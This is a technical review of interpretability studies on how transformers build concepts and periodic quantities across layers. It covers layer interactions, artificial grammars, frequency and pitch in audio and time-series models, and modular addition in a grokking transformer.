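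The zones cover every layer by construction, so a wide zone is not evidence that a concept forms gradually. If layer 10 wrote a concept in one step and later layers did not change it, S(l) would jump at layer 10 and stay flat, but the method would still return a single zone from the first layer to the last. The steepness of S(l) is more informative about how gradually a concept forms than the width of the zone.

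For concepts with several peaks, Henry compared the direction that separated the two classes at a shallow peak with the one at a deep peak. Their average cosine similarity ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. Later layers therefore do more than sharpen a difference along a fixed direction. The model may have two representations of the concept or one whose direction changes gradually, and Henry doesn't determine which.

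None of the study's seven predictions held up. One was that concepts would form in a consistent order across models, but the median rank correlation with the average order was only 0.05 when Henry took each concept's depth from its highest-scoring zone. The correlation was 0.43 when he used the tallest peak, so the result depends heavily on the definition of depth. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the example texts, which may also affect where the peaks fall.

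The method compares only two class means, so it can't show whether the intermediate values of a continuous factor lie on a curve. If the classes were January and July, for example, S(l) could stay constant while the other ten months moved into a ring.

### Whether layers depend on one another

Averaging and correcting make different predictions about what happens to one layer's update when an earlier layer is missing. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured this directly. If h is the residual stream before layer i, and g_i and g_j are the updates that layers i and j compute from their input, the joint effect of the two layers is

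d = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

This is the difference between layer j's update when layer i runs and its update when layer i is skipped. For larger groups, Kim and Lim ran every subset of the layers, skipping the others, and subtracted the effects already accounted for by smaller subsets. They then divided the length of the remaining vector by the length of the last layer's actual update.

The two kinds of refinement give very different values. Suppose the true character count is 40 and the estimate starts at 0. If each of four layers always adds 10, no layer's update depends on another's, and d is zero. If each layer instead halves the remaining error, layer i adds 20 and layer j then adds 10. Without layer i, layer j would have added 20, so d is −10. This is the same size as layer j's actual update, so the ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 for three or more layers that each halve the error.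 If each layer removes only a tenth of the error, the ratio is 0.11 for two layers and 0.01 for three.

Kim and Lim studied five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B at successive stages of pretraining, using groups of two to six adjacent layers. The table shows the ratio for Pythia-410M, averaged over groups of the same size.

| Layers in the group | Random weights | After pretraining |
|---|---|---|
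| 2 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Before training, the ratio drops quickly as the group grows, as it would if each layer made a small correction, but after training it no longer drops quickly. The ratio increased during pretraining in all 35 combinations of model and group size.

To test whether the joint effect matters, Kim and Lim subtracted it from the residual stream after the last layer of the group, and compared this with subtracting a random vector of the same length. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Subtracting the joint effect raised perplexity more in all 35 cases, but the difference varied widely. With three layers in Pythia-6.9B, perplexity rose by a factor of 809 for the joint effect and 2 for the random vector. With four layers in Amber-7B, the factors were 1.1 and 1.04.

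These results are evidence against the simplest form of averaging, in which each layer would write much the same thing if its neighbours were missing. They are compatible with the weak correlations that Liu and colleagues found, also in Pythia-410M, because a layer's update can depend on an earlier update and still point in an unrelated direction. Averaging between groups of cooperating layers also remains possible.

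Skipping layers creates activations that would never occur in normal use. Later layers may process these in unusual ways, which could account for part of the measured joint effect. The study also didn't test distant layers or any particular factor, so it cannot show whether layers jointly build a given curve.

### Ordered steps in a variable number of layers

For natural text, nobody knows the correct sequence of intermediate results, so two studies used artificial grammars, for which the best possible algorithm is known, and looked for that algorithm's steps inside transformers.

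In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated 16-token sentences by repeatedly replacing each hidden symbol with two others, through four levels. The best way to predict the next token takes seven steps. Three upward steps infer the hidden symbols from the tokens, starting with the lowest level, and then four downward steps turn this information into a prediction.

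The researchers trained 8-layer transformers on two such languages, which shared the upper rules but not the lower ones. Linear maps could predict the results of the upward steps from early layers and the results of the downward steps from later layers, in roughly the expected order. A sentence and its translation had the most similar representations in the middle layers, where the algorithm has inferred the upper symbols they share.

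When Doshi and colleagues trained transformers with more layers on the same data, this pattern kept its general form but extended over the whole network, which they describe as the same computation stretched over all available layers. The transformers still need a minimum number of layers, and with fewer their predictions get worse.

Transformers trained on this task don't always follow this sequence. When the training data contained no mixed-language sentences, they behaved more like a shorter algorithm that combines all the downward steps in the final layer. In those models, translations were most similar just before the end.

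Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, studied transformers that had to predict the last token of sentences from a three-level grammar. In the simpler version, where each symbol always split into three, a 3-layer transformer learned one level of rules after another. After layer k, a linear probe could recover the best prediction based on the first k levels.

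In the harder version, each symbol split into two or three, so the model also had to infer which tokens belonged together. Parley trained 6-layer and 12-layer transformers on this task. In both, a probe could identify the highest of the hidden symbols tested from about the middle layer onwards, and the prediction of the last token gradually improved through the second half of the layers.

The middle is layer 3 in one model and layer 6 in the other, so where this step happens depends on how many layers the model has. A 3-layer model never reached the best possible loss, even after long training, and Parley conjectures that four layers are the minimum. Going from 6 layers to 12 barely changed the training curves.

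Together, the two studies show that a model can work in ordered steps and still refine its prediction gradually. The hidden symbols must be available before the model can use them to improve its prediction, but that improvement can be spread over several layers. The symbols are discrete, though, and a continuous factor might behave differently. A similarity profile also doesn't show whether several layers contribute to each step or some merely preserve an earlier result.

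### Removing, swapping and doubling layers

The accounts differ on how changing the layers should affect a curve. In the table, removing or swapping layers means altering a trained model, while doubling means training a new model with twice as many layers.

| Account | Remove one layer | Swap two layers | Double the depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads add separate parts | Part of the range becomes hard to distinguish | No change if both read only the embeddings | Curve appears at the same early layers |
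| Embeddings already hold the curve | Curve at layer 0 unchanged | Curve at layer 0 unchanged | Curve still present at layer 0 |
| Layers average independent estimates | Curve becomes slightly noisier | No change | Error variance halves |
| Each layer corrects the last estimate | Error grows by a fixed factor | Little change if the corrections are similar | Remaining fraction of the error is squared |
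| Ordered steps stretch over the layers | Large damage only if no other layer does that step | Damage if the layers do different steps | Curve appears at the same fraction of the depth |

Averaging gives the most precise prediction of the effect of removing layers. If 32 layers contribute equally, removing two should raise the error variance by a factor of 32/30, or about 7%. Kim and Lim removed pairs of layers from Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers. Removing layers 27 and 28, the least damaging pair in their comparison, raised perplexity from 19.3 to 32.4. This is an 18% increase in the loss, whereas averaging predicts a 7% increase, and only in the part of the loss that depends on depth.

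The effect of removing layers depended on their position far more than it would if every layer contributed equally. Perplexity was 39.7 without layers 22 to 25, but over 8,000 without layers 3 to 6. The later layers of this model may partly average their results, but the early ones clearly do something the others can't. Researchers have also looked for removable layers in time-series models.

Swapping layers does not always distinguish these accounts. If two layers read only the embeddings, swapping them changes nothing, because their outputs are added together and the order of addition doesn't matter. This is true whether they average estimates of the same quantity or contribute different parts of a curve. In Haiku, swapping layers 0 and 1 should impair the model, because the heads in layer 1 use the count from layer 0. Liu and colleagues cite Lad and colleagues as evidence that language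 models tolerate some reordering. This tolerance is consistent with averaging, but also with ordered steps if the swapped layers belong to the same step.

For doubling, the Chinchilla results favour averaging, while the results on artificial grammars favour stretching, with no further benefit once the model has enough layers. Both could be right, since a 6-layer model can already reach the best possible loss on a simple grammar, while natural language leaves much more room for improvement.

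A researcher could apply this test to the character count by training models that differ only in depth and recording the layer where the curve appears. The models that Sinii and Balagansky compared also differed in width, training data and tokenizer, so their results cannot show whether the curve appears at a fixed layer number or at a fixed fraction of the depth.

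## Whether audio and time-series models hold frequency from the first layer

An audio or time-series model receives no token that names a frequency, so whether frequency is present at layer 0 depends on how the model turns the signal into tokens. Most researchers looking for frequency in these models started at a later layer, so we first need to work out what the models' embeddings could contain.

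### What the embeddings can contain

Amazon's Chronos forecasting models differ in how they turn a series into tokens. Chronos-T5 rounds each value to one of 4,096 levels and treats it as a token, so a single embedding cannot contain the frequency of a sine wave. Averaging the embeddings over all positions hardly helps, because over many cycles a slow wave and a fast wave spend the same share of time at each level.

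Chronos-Bolt cuts the series into patches of 16 values and computes each embedding with a small nonlinear network, so the frequency could be linearly decodable before the first layer. The time-series model MOMENT (Goswami, Szafer and colleagues, 2024) splits 512 values into 64 patches of 8 and multiplies each patch by a matrix. As with the earlier patches of three samples, a linear probe can't recover the frequency from one of these embeddings or from their average.

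Music models such as Jukebox and MusicGen get their tokens from a codec, a separately trained neural network that compresses audio into codes from a fixed list. The codec has nonlinear layers, so it could compute frequency before the transformer's first layer.

### Pitch as a helix

In *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?*, Yagi, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the activations of two music-generation models, Jukebox and MusicGen, place notes on a helix that rises with pitch and turns once per octave. They used 36 notes, covering every semitone of three octaves, on 92 synthesised instruments. After each transformer layer (72 in Jukebox, 48 in MusicGen), they averaged the activations over time to get one vector per note.

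For each instrument and layer, they computed the first five principal components of the 36 vectors and tried all ten ways of choosing three of them. To each choice they fitted the curve

y(p) = h(p) c + r(p) (cos θ(p) u + sin θ(p) v)

Here p is the note's number, from 1 to 36, the vector c is the axis of the helix, and u and v span the plane in which it turns. The height h, radius r and angle θ all change linearly with p. The angle could advance by 30 to 90 degrees per semitone, so one turn could take from four semitones to twelve semitones, a full octave.

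The score, called Helicality, is the reciprocal of the mean squared distance between the notes' positions x_p and the fitted curve:

Helicality = 1 / ((1/36) Σ |x_p − y(p)|²)

Random points in three dimensions scored 0.371 on average. In Jukebox, every instrument scored higher than this at its best layer, from 0.812 for the ocarina to 9.410 for the Hammond organ. The average over instruments was 2.28 in Jukebox and 1.16 in MusicGen. Instruments that scored well in one model also tended to score well in the other (correlation 0.59).

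These numbers are easier to interpret as shares of variance. The random score is about what we would expect if each of the three coordinates had a variance of 1. On that assumption, the helix accounts for 85% of the variance at a score of 2.28 and 71% at a score of 1.16.

The random baseline is easy to beat. If the notes lay in order along a straight line and varied at random in the other two directions, the mean squared error would be about 2 and the score about 0.5, even with no octave structure. Each Jukebox score is also the best of 720 fits (ten choices of components at each of 72 layers), whereas the baseline is an average.

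Smoothness alone probably can't explain the high scores, though. According to the earlier random-walk formula, the first five components of a random walk complete at most two and a half waves over the 36 notes, but a helix with one turn per octave needs three.

A helix can score high without turning once per octave. In Jukebox, the helix for the Hammond organ turned once per octave, but the one for a clean electric guitar turned twice, which put notes six semitones apart at the same angle.

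### Overtones and octaves

To find out what produces the helix, Yagi and colleagues synthesised tones in 137 versions. Each version contained the fundamental frequency f and some of the components at 2f to 8f, f/2, f/3 and f/4. The components were either equally loud or quieter the further they were from f. The table shows some of the results for Jukebox.

| Components besides f | Relative loudness | Best layer | Helicality |
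|---|---|---|---|
| f/2, 2f, 4f, 8f | Decreasing | 52 | 7.744 |
| f/4, f/2, 2f, 4f, 8f | Decreasing | 51 | 7.688 |
| f/2, 2f | Equal | 50 | 6.906 |
| f/2, 2f | Decreasing | 56 | 6.469 |
| f/4, f/2, 2f, 4f, 8f | Equal | 53 | 5.097 |
| None (pure tone) | – | 21 | 0.619 |
| 7f, 8f | Decreasing | 0 | 0.583 |

The five best versions contained only components that lie whole octaves from f, and their scores peaked between layers 50 and 56. In a regression over all versions, components at octaves generally raised the score while others lowered it. The ranking was much the same for MusicGen.

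Pure tones ranked 133rd out of 137 on Helicality, with a score of 0.619. This is above the random baseline but not far above what a straight line would get. The ocarina, whose sound is close to a pure tone, had the lowest score of the real instruments. Jukebox may still represent the frequency of a pure tone very accurately, because Helicality measures the fit to a helix, not how well a probe can decode the frequency.

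Tones an octave apart resemble each other physically when they have many octave components. The best version has five components and shares four of them with the same tone an octave higher, while two pure tones an octave apart share none. If Jukebox had learned octave equivalence as a general rule about frequency, it should have placed pure tones on a helix too. The results suggest that the helix depends on overlaps in the sound itself, much like the helix that Lostanlen and colleagues recovered from recordings without a neural network.

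Those overlaps are already in the audio, so the codec could have passed them on. Yagi and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the helix originates in the transformer or in earlier representations. The average score over instruments peaked in Jukebox's deeper layers, but this could happen if the codec supplied a rough helix and the transformer made it cleaner. Measuring the Helicality of the embeddings, averaged over time in the same way, would help settle this, but the study does not include that baseline.

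### Frequency features in the encoder of Chronos

Chronos-T5's encoder processes the known part of a series, and its decoder uses the encoder's output to produce the forecast. The largest version has 24 blocks (layers) in each. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on this version's activations at six places, including encoder blocks 5, 11 and 23, counting from 0.

Each autoencoder had 8,192 features. Mishra labelled them by correlating their activity with known properties of synthetic series, such as trends, sudden changes of level and sweeps through a range of frequencies. Only 17% of the features at the six places received a label.

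| Label | Block 5 | Block 11 | Block 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High frequency | 97 | 91 | 668 |
| Low frequency | 10 | under 10 | 456 |
| Seasonality | 12 | 45 | 1,439 |
| Upward level shift | 66 | 1,024 | 1,097 |
| Share of features labelled | 4.9% | 25.8% | 59.8% |

Mishra describes a hierarchy, with low-level frequency features in early layers, detection of abrupt changes in the middle, and a broad range of concepts at the end. High frequency is the most common label at block 5, but the final block has almost seven times as many high-frequency features, so the counts don't show that early layers specialise in frequency.

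Mishra's results also can't show where frequency first appears, because Mishra did not measure the embeddings or the five blocks before block 5. We can't use the number of features to judge how accurately a layer represents frequency either, since a sparse autoencoder can split one curve into many features.

To test which features matter, Mishra set one feature at a time to zero, put the decoded activation back into the model and measured the forecast error. The error measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a forecast distribution with the true value and is lower for better forecasts. All 392 ablations increased the error, by at most 26.32 at block 5, 38.61 at block 11 and 11.65 at block 23.

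Mishra also removed up to 64 features cumulatively. The error rose from 7.05 to 21.54 at block 5 and from 2.61 to 25.32 at block 11, but at block 23 it fell from 3.62 to 2.73. Since block 11 had many level-shift features and few seasonality features, Mishra concludes that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognising periodic patterns.

The ablations do not fully support this conclusion. Mishra does not break the results down by label, and about three quarters of the features at block 11 had no label, so the most important features there may be unrelated to level shifts. All the ablations used one collection of datasets, which records the temperature of electricity transformers.

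Part of the effect may also come from the autoencoder. In a larger run at block 23, removing any one of 200 features increased the error by almost the same amount, with a mean of 2.37 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The features are unlikely to be equally important. Each ablation also replaces the original activation with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, and this replacement alone could increase the error equally for every feature. It could not easily explain the variation at block 11, where the median increase was 1.26 and the largest was about 30 times that.

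### Frequency in the decoder of Chronos-Bolt

Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, probed the smallest Chronos-Bolt model after each of its four decoder blocks and after its output layer. Each input was a single sine wave of 512 samples, treated as one second of signal, with a frequency between 2 and 250 Hz. In seven tasks, a probe classified the frequency as above or below a threshold.

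They scored the probes by minimum description length, which rewards a probe for learning quickly as well as for being accurate. The probe receives the examples in batches and must predict each batch before training on it. Its total loss in bits, L, is the length of the message needed to transmit the correct answers with the probe's help. The score is

1 − L / L₀

where L₀ is the length for random guessing. With 1,000 two-way decisions, guessing costs 1,000 bits. A probe that needs only 50 bits scores 0.95.

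The scores were close to 1 after all four decoder blocks. With random labels they were 0 or lower, so the probes had not simply memorised the examples. After the output layer, accuracy ranged from 86% for the lowest threshold to over 99% for the highest.

Every decoder block in Chronos-Bolt can attend to the encoder's finished output, and the encoder may have computed the frequency at any depth. Near-perfect scores after the first decoder block therefore don't show that the model represents frequency from its first layer. Pagani and colleagues recommend studying the encoder next for this reason.

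Accuracy dropped at a few isolated frequencies, including 32, 160 and 224 Hz. These three are multiples of 32 Hz, so a patch of 16 samples holds a whole number of cycles and every patch is identical. Pagani and colleagues consider this the main cause. However, a single patch of 16 clean samples is enough to determine the frequency, even if every patch is the same. Accuracy also dropped at 112 Hz, which is not a multiple of 32 Hz, but not at 96 Hz, which is.

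A shortage of training examples may also have contributed to the probes' failures at some frequencies. The researchers used only distinct time shifts of each wave, and by their formula a 32 Hz wave has 15 of these, a 112 Hz wave has 31, and a 33 Hz wave has 511 (subject to an upper limit).

In a second experiment, Pagani and colleagues removed all linearly decodable information about whether the frequency was high or low, then let the model continue the wave. The typical error in the continuation's frequency rose from 137.7 Hz to at most 140.8 Hz. But always outputting a frequency of zero would give an error of only about 145 Hz, so the model had little room to get worse. Even without the removal, the model continued waves accurately only up to about 25 Hz and failed completely above 130 Hz, so the probes could decode frequencies that the model did not reproduce.

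### From absent to present in one block

The clearest evidence about the first layer comes from models for tables of data. A prior-data fitted network is a transformer trained on many synthetic datasets to predict the outputs for new inputs from example inputs and outputs. TabPFN, a widely used one, can fill in a column of a table without further training. Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, gave such networks 250 points of a sine wave, each with a time and a value, and recorded the activations at the positions where the networks had to predict the wave.

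One experiment used 500 waves with random phases and frequencies between 0.5 and 5 Hz. Across all pairs of waves, the difference in frequency correlated with the distance between their average activations at 0.765 in the last block of TabPFN 2.5 and at 0.615 to 0.938 in five other networks. A linear probe recovered the frequency with an R² of 0.993 in TabPFN 2.5 and at least 0.967 in the others.

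The correlation was highest before the last block. In TabPFN 2.5, which has 24 blocks, it levelled off near 0.93 by block 12 and declined towards the end. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the final blocks shift towards preparing the prediction. This would also fit the weaker results at the output layer of Chronos-Bolt.

One network in the study, DVA-PFN, cannot represent the wave's frequency at its prediction positions at layer 0. The vector at each of these positions starts as an encoding of the time alone, and all the waves used the same times, so the starting vectors were identical for every frequency. The wave's values can enter these vectors only through attention.

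Sharma and colleagues ran DVA-PFN on two waves, A and B, and replaced the activations for A with those for B at one depth. They measured the effect as

1 − MSE(patched, B) / MSE(A, B)

where each MSE is the mean squared difference between two predictions. The effect is 0 if the prediction stays at A and 1 if it moves all the way to B. Replacing the starting vectors had an effect of 0.000, and replacing the activations after the first of six blocks had an effect of 0.999.

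Replacing the whole activation transfers the wave's phase as well as its frequency, so this experiment alone does not isolate frequency. But the correlation between distance and frequency also peaked, at 0.95, in the second plotted layer. In this network, frequency is absent at the start, and one round of attention is enough to add it.

Sharma and colleagues also tested an untrained DVA-PFN with random weights. A nonlinear probe still recovered the frequency almost perfectly, but a linear probe had an R² of only 0.18. Training therefore made the frequency linearly decodable, although attention with random weights already gathered enough information to determine it.

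The training data did not have to contain waves. The researchers trained a small network only on outputs from decision trees, which are constant over stretches of the input and jump in between. A linear probe recovered the frequency of sine waves with an R² of 0.951, compared with 0.089 before training. They hypothesize that any network of this kind has to infer how fast the output varies, because this determines how far away an example can be and still be useful. They do not explain how attention computes the frequency.

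### Mixtures of waves

In *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025) trained linear probes at every layer of Chronos and MOMENT, using seven kinds of synthetic series. In most cases, the probes had nearly reached their best performance by the second layer. Parameters were least linearly accessible for sine waves with randomly stretched time and for sums of several sine waves, which matters because real signals seldom consist of one wave.

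This seems to contradict the near-perfect probes of Pagani and colleagues, but deciding whether a single clean wave is above or below a threshold is much easier than recovering the frequencies, amplitudes and phases of several waves at once.

The same drop appears within one network, DVA-PFN. A linear probe had an R² of 0.98 for the frequency of a single wave and 0.96 for the two frequencies of a mixture. When the targets also included the two amplitudes, the average R² was 0.50. A nonlinear probe's R² also fell, from 0.999 with one parameter to 0.333 with six. A probe that could weight the positions differently, instead of averaging over them, reached 0.404 with six parameters. Averaging over positions, which Pandey, Neog and Jajoo also did, may therefore hide some of what the model represents.

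Mixtures also make it harder to define the target. A sum of two waves is the same whichever wave is listed first, so unless the researcher lists the frequencies in a fixed order, such as slowest first, the best possible prediction for each is the average of the two. If the frequencies are independent, this limits R² to 0.5 even if the model has identified both perfectly.

The comparison with other kinds of series also depends on the score. Pandey, Neog and Jajoo used the mean squared error of the parameters, which varies with their units and range, so an error in a trend's slope can be compared with an error in a frequency only after rescaling.

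The plots run from layer 0 to layer 6 in Chronos and from layer 0 to layer 12 in MOMENT, so layer 0 is probably the embedding. A linear probe for frequency has to fail at MOMENT's embedding, so an improvement at a later layer would show that the layers had made the frequency linearly decodable, though not necessarily by gathering it from other positions, since a single patch may already determine it.

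### Periods in sequences of numbers

A language model can also receive a periodic series as text. In *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B comma-separated sequences of three-digit numbers with periods from 2 to 64 numbers, along with constant and chaotic sequences. Each number was one token. Neither a single token nor any other stretch shorter than one full repeat can contain the period.

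Bao and colleagues treated the tokens as points in a network, with attention weights as link strengths, and measured how well connected the network was. In long sequences, constant and periodic inputs produced better-connected networks than chaotic ones, but they did not try to decode the period.

The model needed several repeats of a long-period sequence before its attention patterns clearly differed from those for chaotic sequences. As the context grew, connectivity first fell for periods 32 and 64, then began to rise at 300 tokens for period 32 and 400 tokens for period 64. Half of the tokens are commas, so the rises began after about 4.7 and 3.1 repeats, respectively.

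Every comma has the same embedding, but in a sequence that alternated between two numbers, the commas' final-layer representations fell into two groups that matched the alternation. The layers must have brought this information to the commas from other positions. The information may not be the period, since copying the preceding number to each comma would also produce two groups.

Bao and colleagues averaged their main measures over all layers and report that the layer-by-layer results broadly follow the same trends. We can't tell from this at which layer a comma first carries the information.

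### Seasonality and removable layers

A model may be able to forecast a periodic series without representing frequency, by finding an earlier stretch that resembles the most recent values and copying what came next. *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that forecasting models copy patterns from their context in this way and also have a seasonality bias, and it traces both behaviours to specific attention heads.

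It also finds that every model it examined still works well without some entire layers, and that the redundancy is in the middle layers. Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, compared layers with each other and found a related pattern, in which blocks of layers had similar representations, so some layers could be removed to speed up the model. Changing the activations could also steer forecasts towards periodic patterns or trends.

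Both studies suggest that middle layers often repeat or slightly adjust what earlier layers have computed. This fits the view that layers refine a shared estimate, but it is weak evidence about frequency because overall comparisons of layers can miss a small curve. A model may also forecast well after losing a layer because copying heads in other layers continue the pattern.

### What the studies measured

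The table compares the eight studies, including whether they have an embedding baseline (a measurement at layer 0).

| Study | Tokens | Factor | Layers measured | Method | Embedding baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yagi and colleagues | Codec codes | Pitch and octave | All transformer layers | Fitted helix | None | Helix clearest in deeper layers, weak for pure tones |
| Mishra | One value | Frequency, seasonality, level shifts and others | Encoder blocks 5, 11 and 23, three places in the decoder | Sparse autoencoders, ablation | None | Frequency features by block 5, many more at block 23 |
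| Pagani and colleagues | Patch of 16 values | Frequency band of one wave | Four decoder blocks, output layer | Description-length probes, erasure | None | Almost perfect in the blocks, weaker at the output |
| Pandey, Neog and Jajoo | One value (Chronos), patch of 8 (MOMENT) | Parameters of mixed and stretched waves, and others | All layers | Linear probes | Probably layer 0 | Waves among the hardest to decode |
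| Sharma and colleagues | One data point | Frequency of one wave | All blocks in two networks, last block in the others | Distances, probes, patching | Yes, in DVA-PFN | Absent at the start of DVA-PFN, present after one block |
| Bao and colleagues | One three-digit number | Period | All layers, mostly averaged | Attention networks | None for the period | Longer periods need more context |
| Wiliński and colleagues | Depends on the model | Periodicity, trend | Layers compared with each other | Similarity, steering | Not applicable | Blocks of similar layers |
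| *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* | Depends on the model | Seasonality bias | Heads and whole layers | Removal | Not applicable | Specific heads responsible, some layers removable |

Only DVA-PFN has a clear result both before and after the first layer. Chronos-T5's tokenization means that a single embedding can't contain a wave's frequency, but we don't know which encoder block first represents it. For Chronos-Bolt, Jukebox and MusicGen, frequency could already be present in the transformer's input, but the studies of these models did not check.

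### Which disagreements are real

Some of the apparent conflicts come from different meanings of "frequency". In DVA-PFN, the frequency of a wave is available after one block, while in Jukebox the pitch helix is clearest after more than 50 layers. But a pitch helix also brings notes an octave apart closer together than their frequencies alone would place them. C3 and C4 have frequencies of about 131 and 262 Hz, so a model that represents only frequency would place C4 much nearer to D4 than to C3. Jukebox could therefore have an accurate curve for frequency in its first layer and a helix only much later.

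Seasonality also differs from frequency. Hourly electricity demand may repeat every 24 values, but a sharp evening peak adds components at two, three and more cycles per day. A feature can detect the daily repetition without responding to any one of these frequencies. The frequency features at block 5 of Chronos-T5 are therefore consistent with most of its seasonality features being at block 23.

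In the study of number sequences, Bao and colleagues use "high frequency" to describe activations that differ sharply between tokens with strong attention links, not to describe the input. Chaotic sequences have more of this high-frequency energy than periodic ones, but that doesn't show how fast the numbers oscillate.

Differences in tokens explain other apparent conflicts. For example, finding frequency in the embeddings of Chronos-Bolt would not contradict its absence from those of Chronos-T5, because the two models use different kinds of tokens.

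Two disagreements are harder to explain away. One is whether frequency appears all at once or gradually. Sharma and colleagues write that the encoding emerges in the first attention step in both DVA-PFN and TabPFN. The evidence is strong for DVA-PFN, but in TabPFN the correlation with frequency does not level off until about halfway through the network. Perhaps TabPFN's first block supplies a rough estimate and later blocks refine it. A linear probe for frequency at every block, including layer 0, would show how much each block adds.

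The other is about how far forecasting models depend on periodicity. Mishra concludes that Chronos relies mainly on abrupt changes, while *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* finds heads that push forecasts towards seasonal patterns in several models. The choice of data may explain some of the difference, since Mishra tested only temperatures from electrical transformers. A direct test would be to remove the seasonality features and the level-shift features of Chronos-T5 separately, using both strongly seasonal series and series with sudden jumps. If Mishra is right, removing the level-shift features should worsen forecasts more than removing the seasonality features, even on the seasonal series.

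## Whether layers compute a new periodic quantity or pass one on

When a ring appears at some layer, the layers may have computed a new quantity or copied a ring from an earlier layer or another position. In DVA-PFN, for example, one round of attention was enough to add a wave's frequency to positions that lacked it, but Sharma and colleagues did not explain the calculation. Modular addition is a clearer test because we know exactly what the layers have to calculate. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. A trained network typically places the numbers on rings in its embeddings. But one number's embedding can't contain the ring for the sum, because the sum also depends on the other number.

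### Adding hours on a clock

Hours on a 12-hour clock add modulo 12, so 7 + 8 is 3. Suppose that each hour takes up 30 degrees and that a model represents it by the cosine and sine of its angle. Then 7 is at 210 degrees, or (−0.866, −0.5), and 8 is at 240 degrees, or (−0.5, −0.866). The angle-addition formulas are

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For these two hours they give

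cos(A + B) = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0

sin(A + B) = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock.

Every term in the formulas multiplies a coordinate of one hour by a coordinate of the other, and no weighted sum of the coordinates can reproduce these products. If all pairs of hours are equally likely, cos(A + B) averages to zero for any fixed A and for any fixed B, so a linear probe given both rings predicts it with an R² of exactly zero. If a linear probe can recover the ring for the sum at some layer, a nonlinear step must therefore have produced that ring.

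Adding the two vectors still gets part of the way. For 7 and 8 the result is (−1.366, −1.366), which points to 225 degrees, halfway between the two hours. For 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, it is (1.366, 1.366), at 45 degrees. These directions are opposite, but doubling either angle gives 90 degrees, the correct answer. An MLP can double the angle approximately. If the sum vector is (x, y), the two quantities

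|x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

come to 0 and 1.93 for both pairs of hours, so both now point to 3 o'clock. Each absolute value takes two neurons that set negative numbers to zero, which makes eight in total. Other answers can be a few degrees off, with 1 o'clock at 27 degrees instead of 30. Opposite hours such as 2 and 8 cancel, and the answer is lost.

Zhong and colleagues (2023) named two methods, Clock and Pizza. A network uses Clock if its attention layer already produces the angle of the sum, and Pizza if attention only adds the two vectors.

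### A transformer that learned to add

The classic analysis of a trained network is *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), who trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The model had four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. Each input had three tokens, a, b and "=", and the model gave its answer at the last one. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorised them, but it took around 10,000 passes through the data to answer new pairs correctly, a delay that researchers call grokking.

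The embeddings had substantial variance in only six harmonics, and the rest of the model used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. In harmonic 14, the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the ring 14 times. Because 113 is prime, each number still has its own place on every ring.

Once the model has the cosine and sine for a + b, it can score each candidate answer c by

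cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

where w is 2πk/113 for harmonic k. This is a weighted sum of the two computed values, so it needs no further nonlinear step. The correct answer scores 1, but with only one harmonic some wrong answers score almost as much. In harmonic 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. In harmonic 35 it scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out.

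In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken and colleagues compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. On the clock, harmonic 4 repeats every three hours, so it gives the remainder after division by 3, while harmonic 3 gives the remainder after division by 4. For 7 + 8 the remainders are 0 and 3, and 3 o'clock is the only hour that fits both. With a prime modulus, the harmonics can narrow down the answer only approximately, but the number of harmonics needed grows with just the logarithm of the modulus.

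To check that the model depends on these harmonics, Nanda and colleagues removed them from the output scores. The loss, originally 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, rose substantially when they removed any one of the five and fell by 70% when they kept only the five. They also identified ten directions in the MLP's activations, two for each harmonic. In each direction, a single sine or cosine of the sum accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, above the 4.73 that the model would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

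### Where the products arise

An attention head multiplies what it copies by its attention weights, and both can depend on the input. In Nanda and colleagues' model, each head's weight on a was close to

s = ½ + α(cos wa − cos wb)

plus a similar term with sines, which we can leave out here. The weight on b was 1 − s. If the head copies the sine of each number, it writes

s sin wa + (1 − s) sin wb = ½(sin wa + sin wb) + α(cos wa − cos wb)(sin wa − sin wb)

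Multiplying out the last two brackets gives some terms that involve only a or only b, plus −sin wa cos wb − cos wa sin wb, which equals −sin(w(a + b)). A single head can therefore write the sine of the sum.

Two of the four heads worked roughly like this, one in harmonic 35 and one in harmonic 52. The other two copied nearly identical vectors but had opposite attention patterns. The weight on *a* was *s* in one head and 1 − *s* in the other, so their products cancelled and left a stronger copy of the embeddings.

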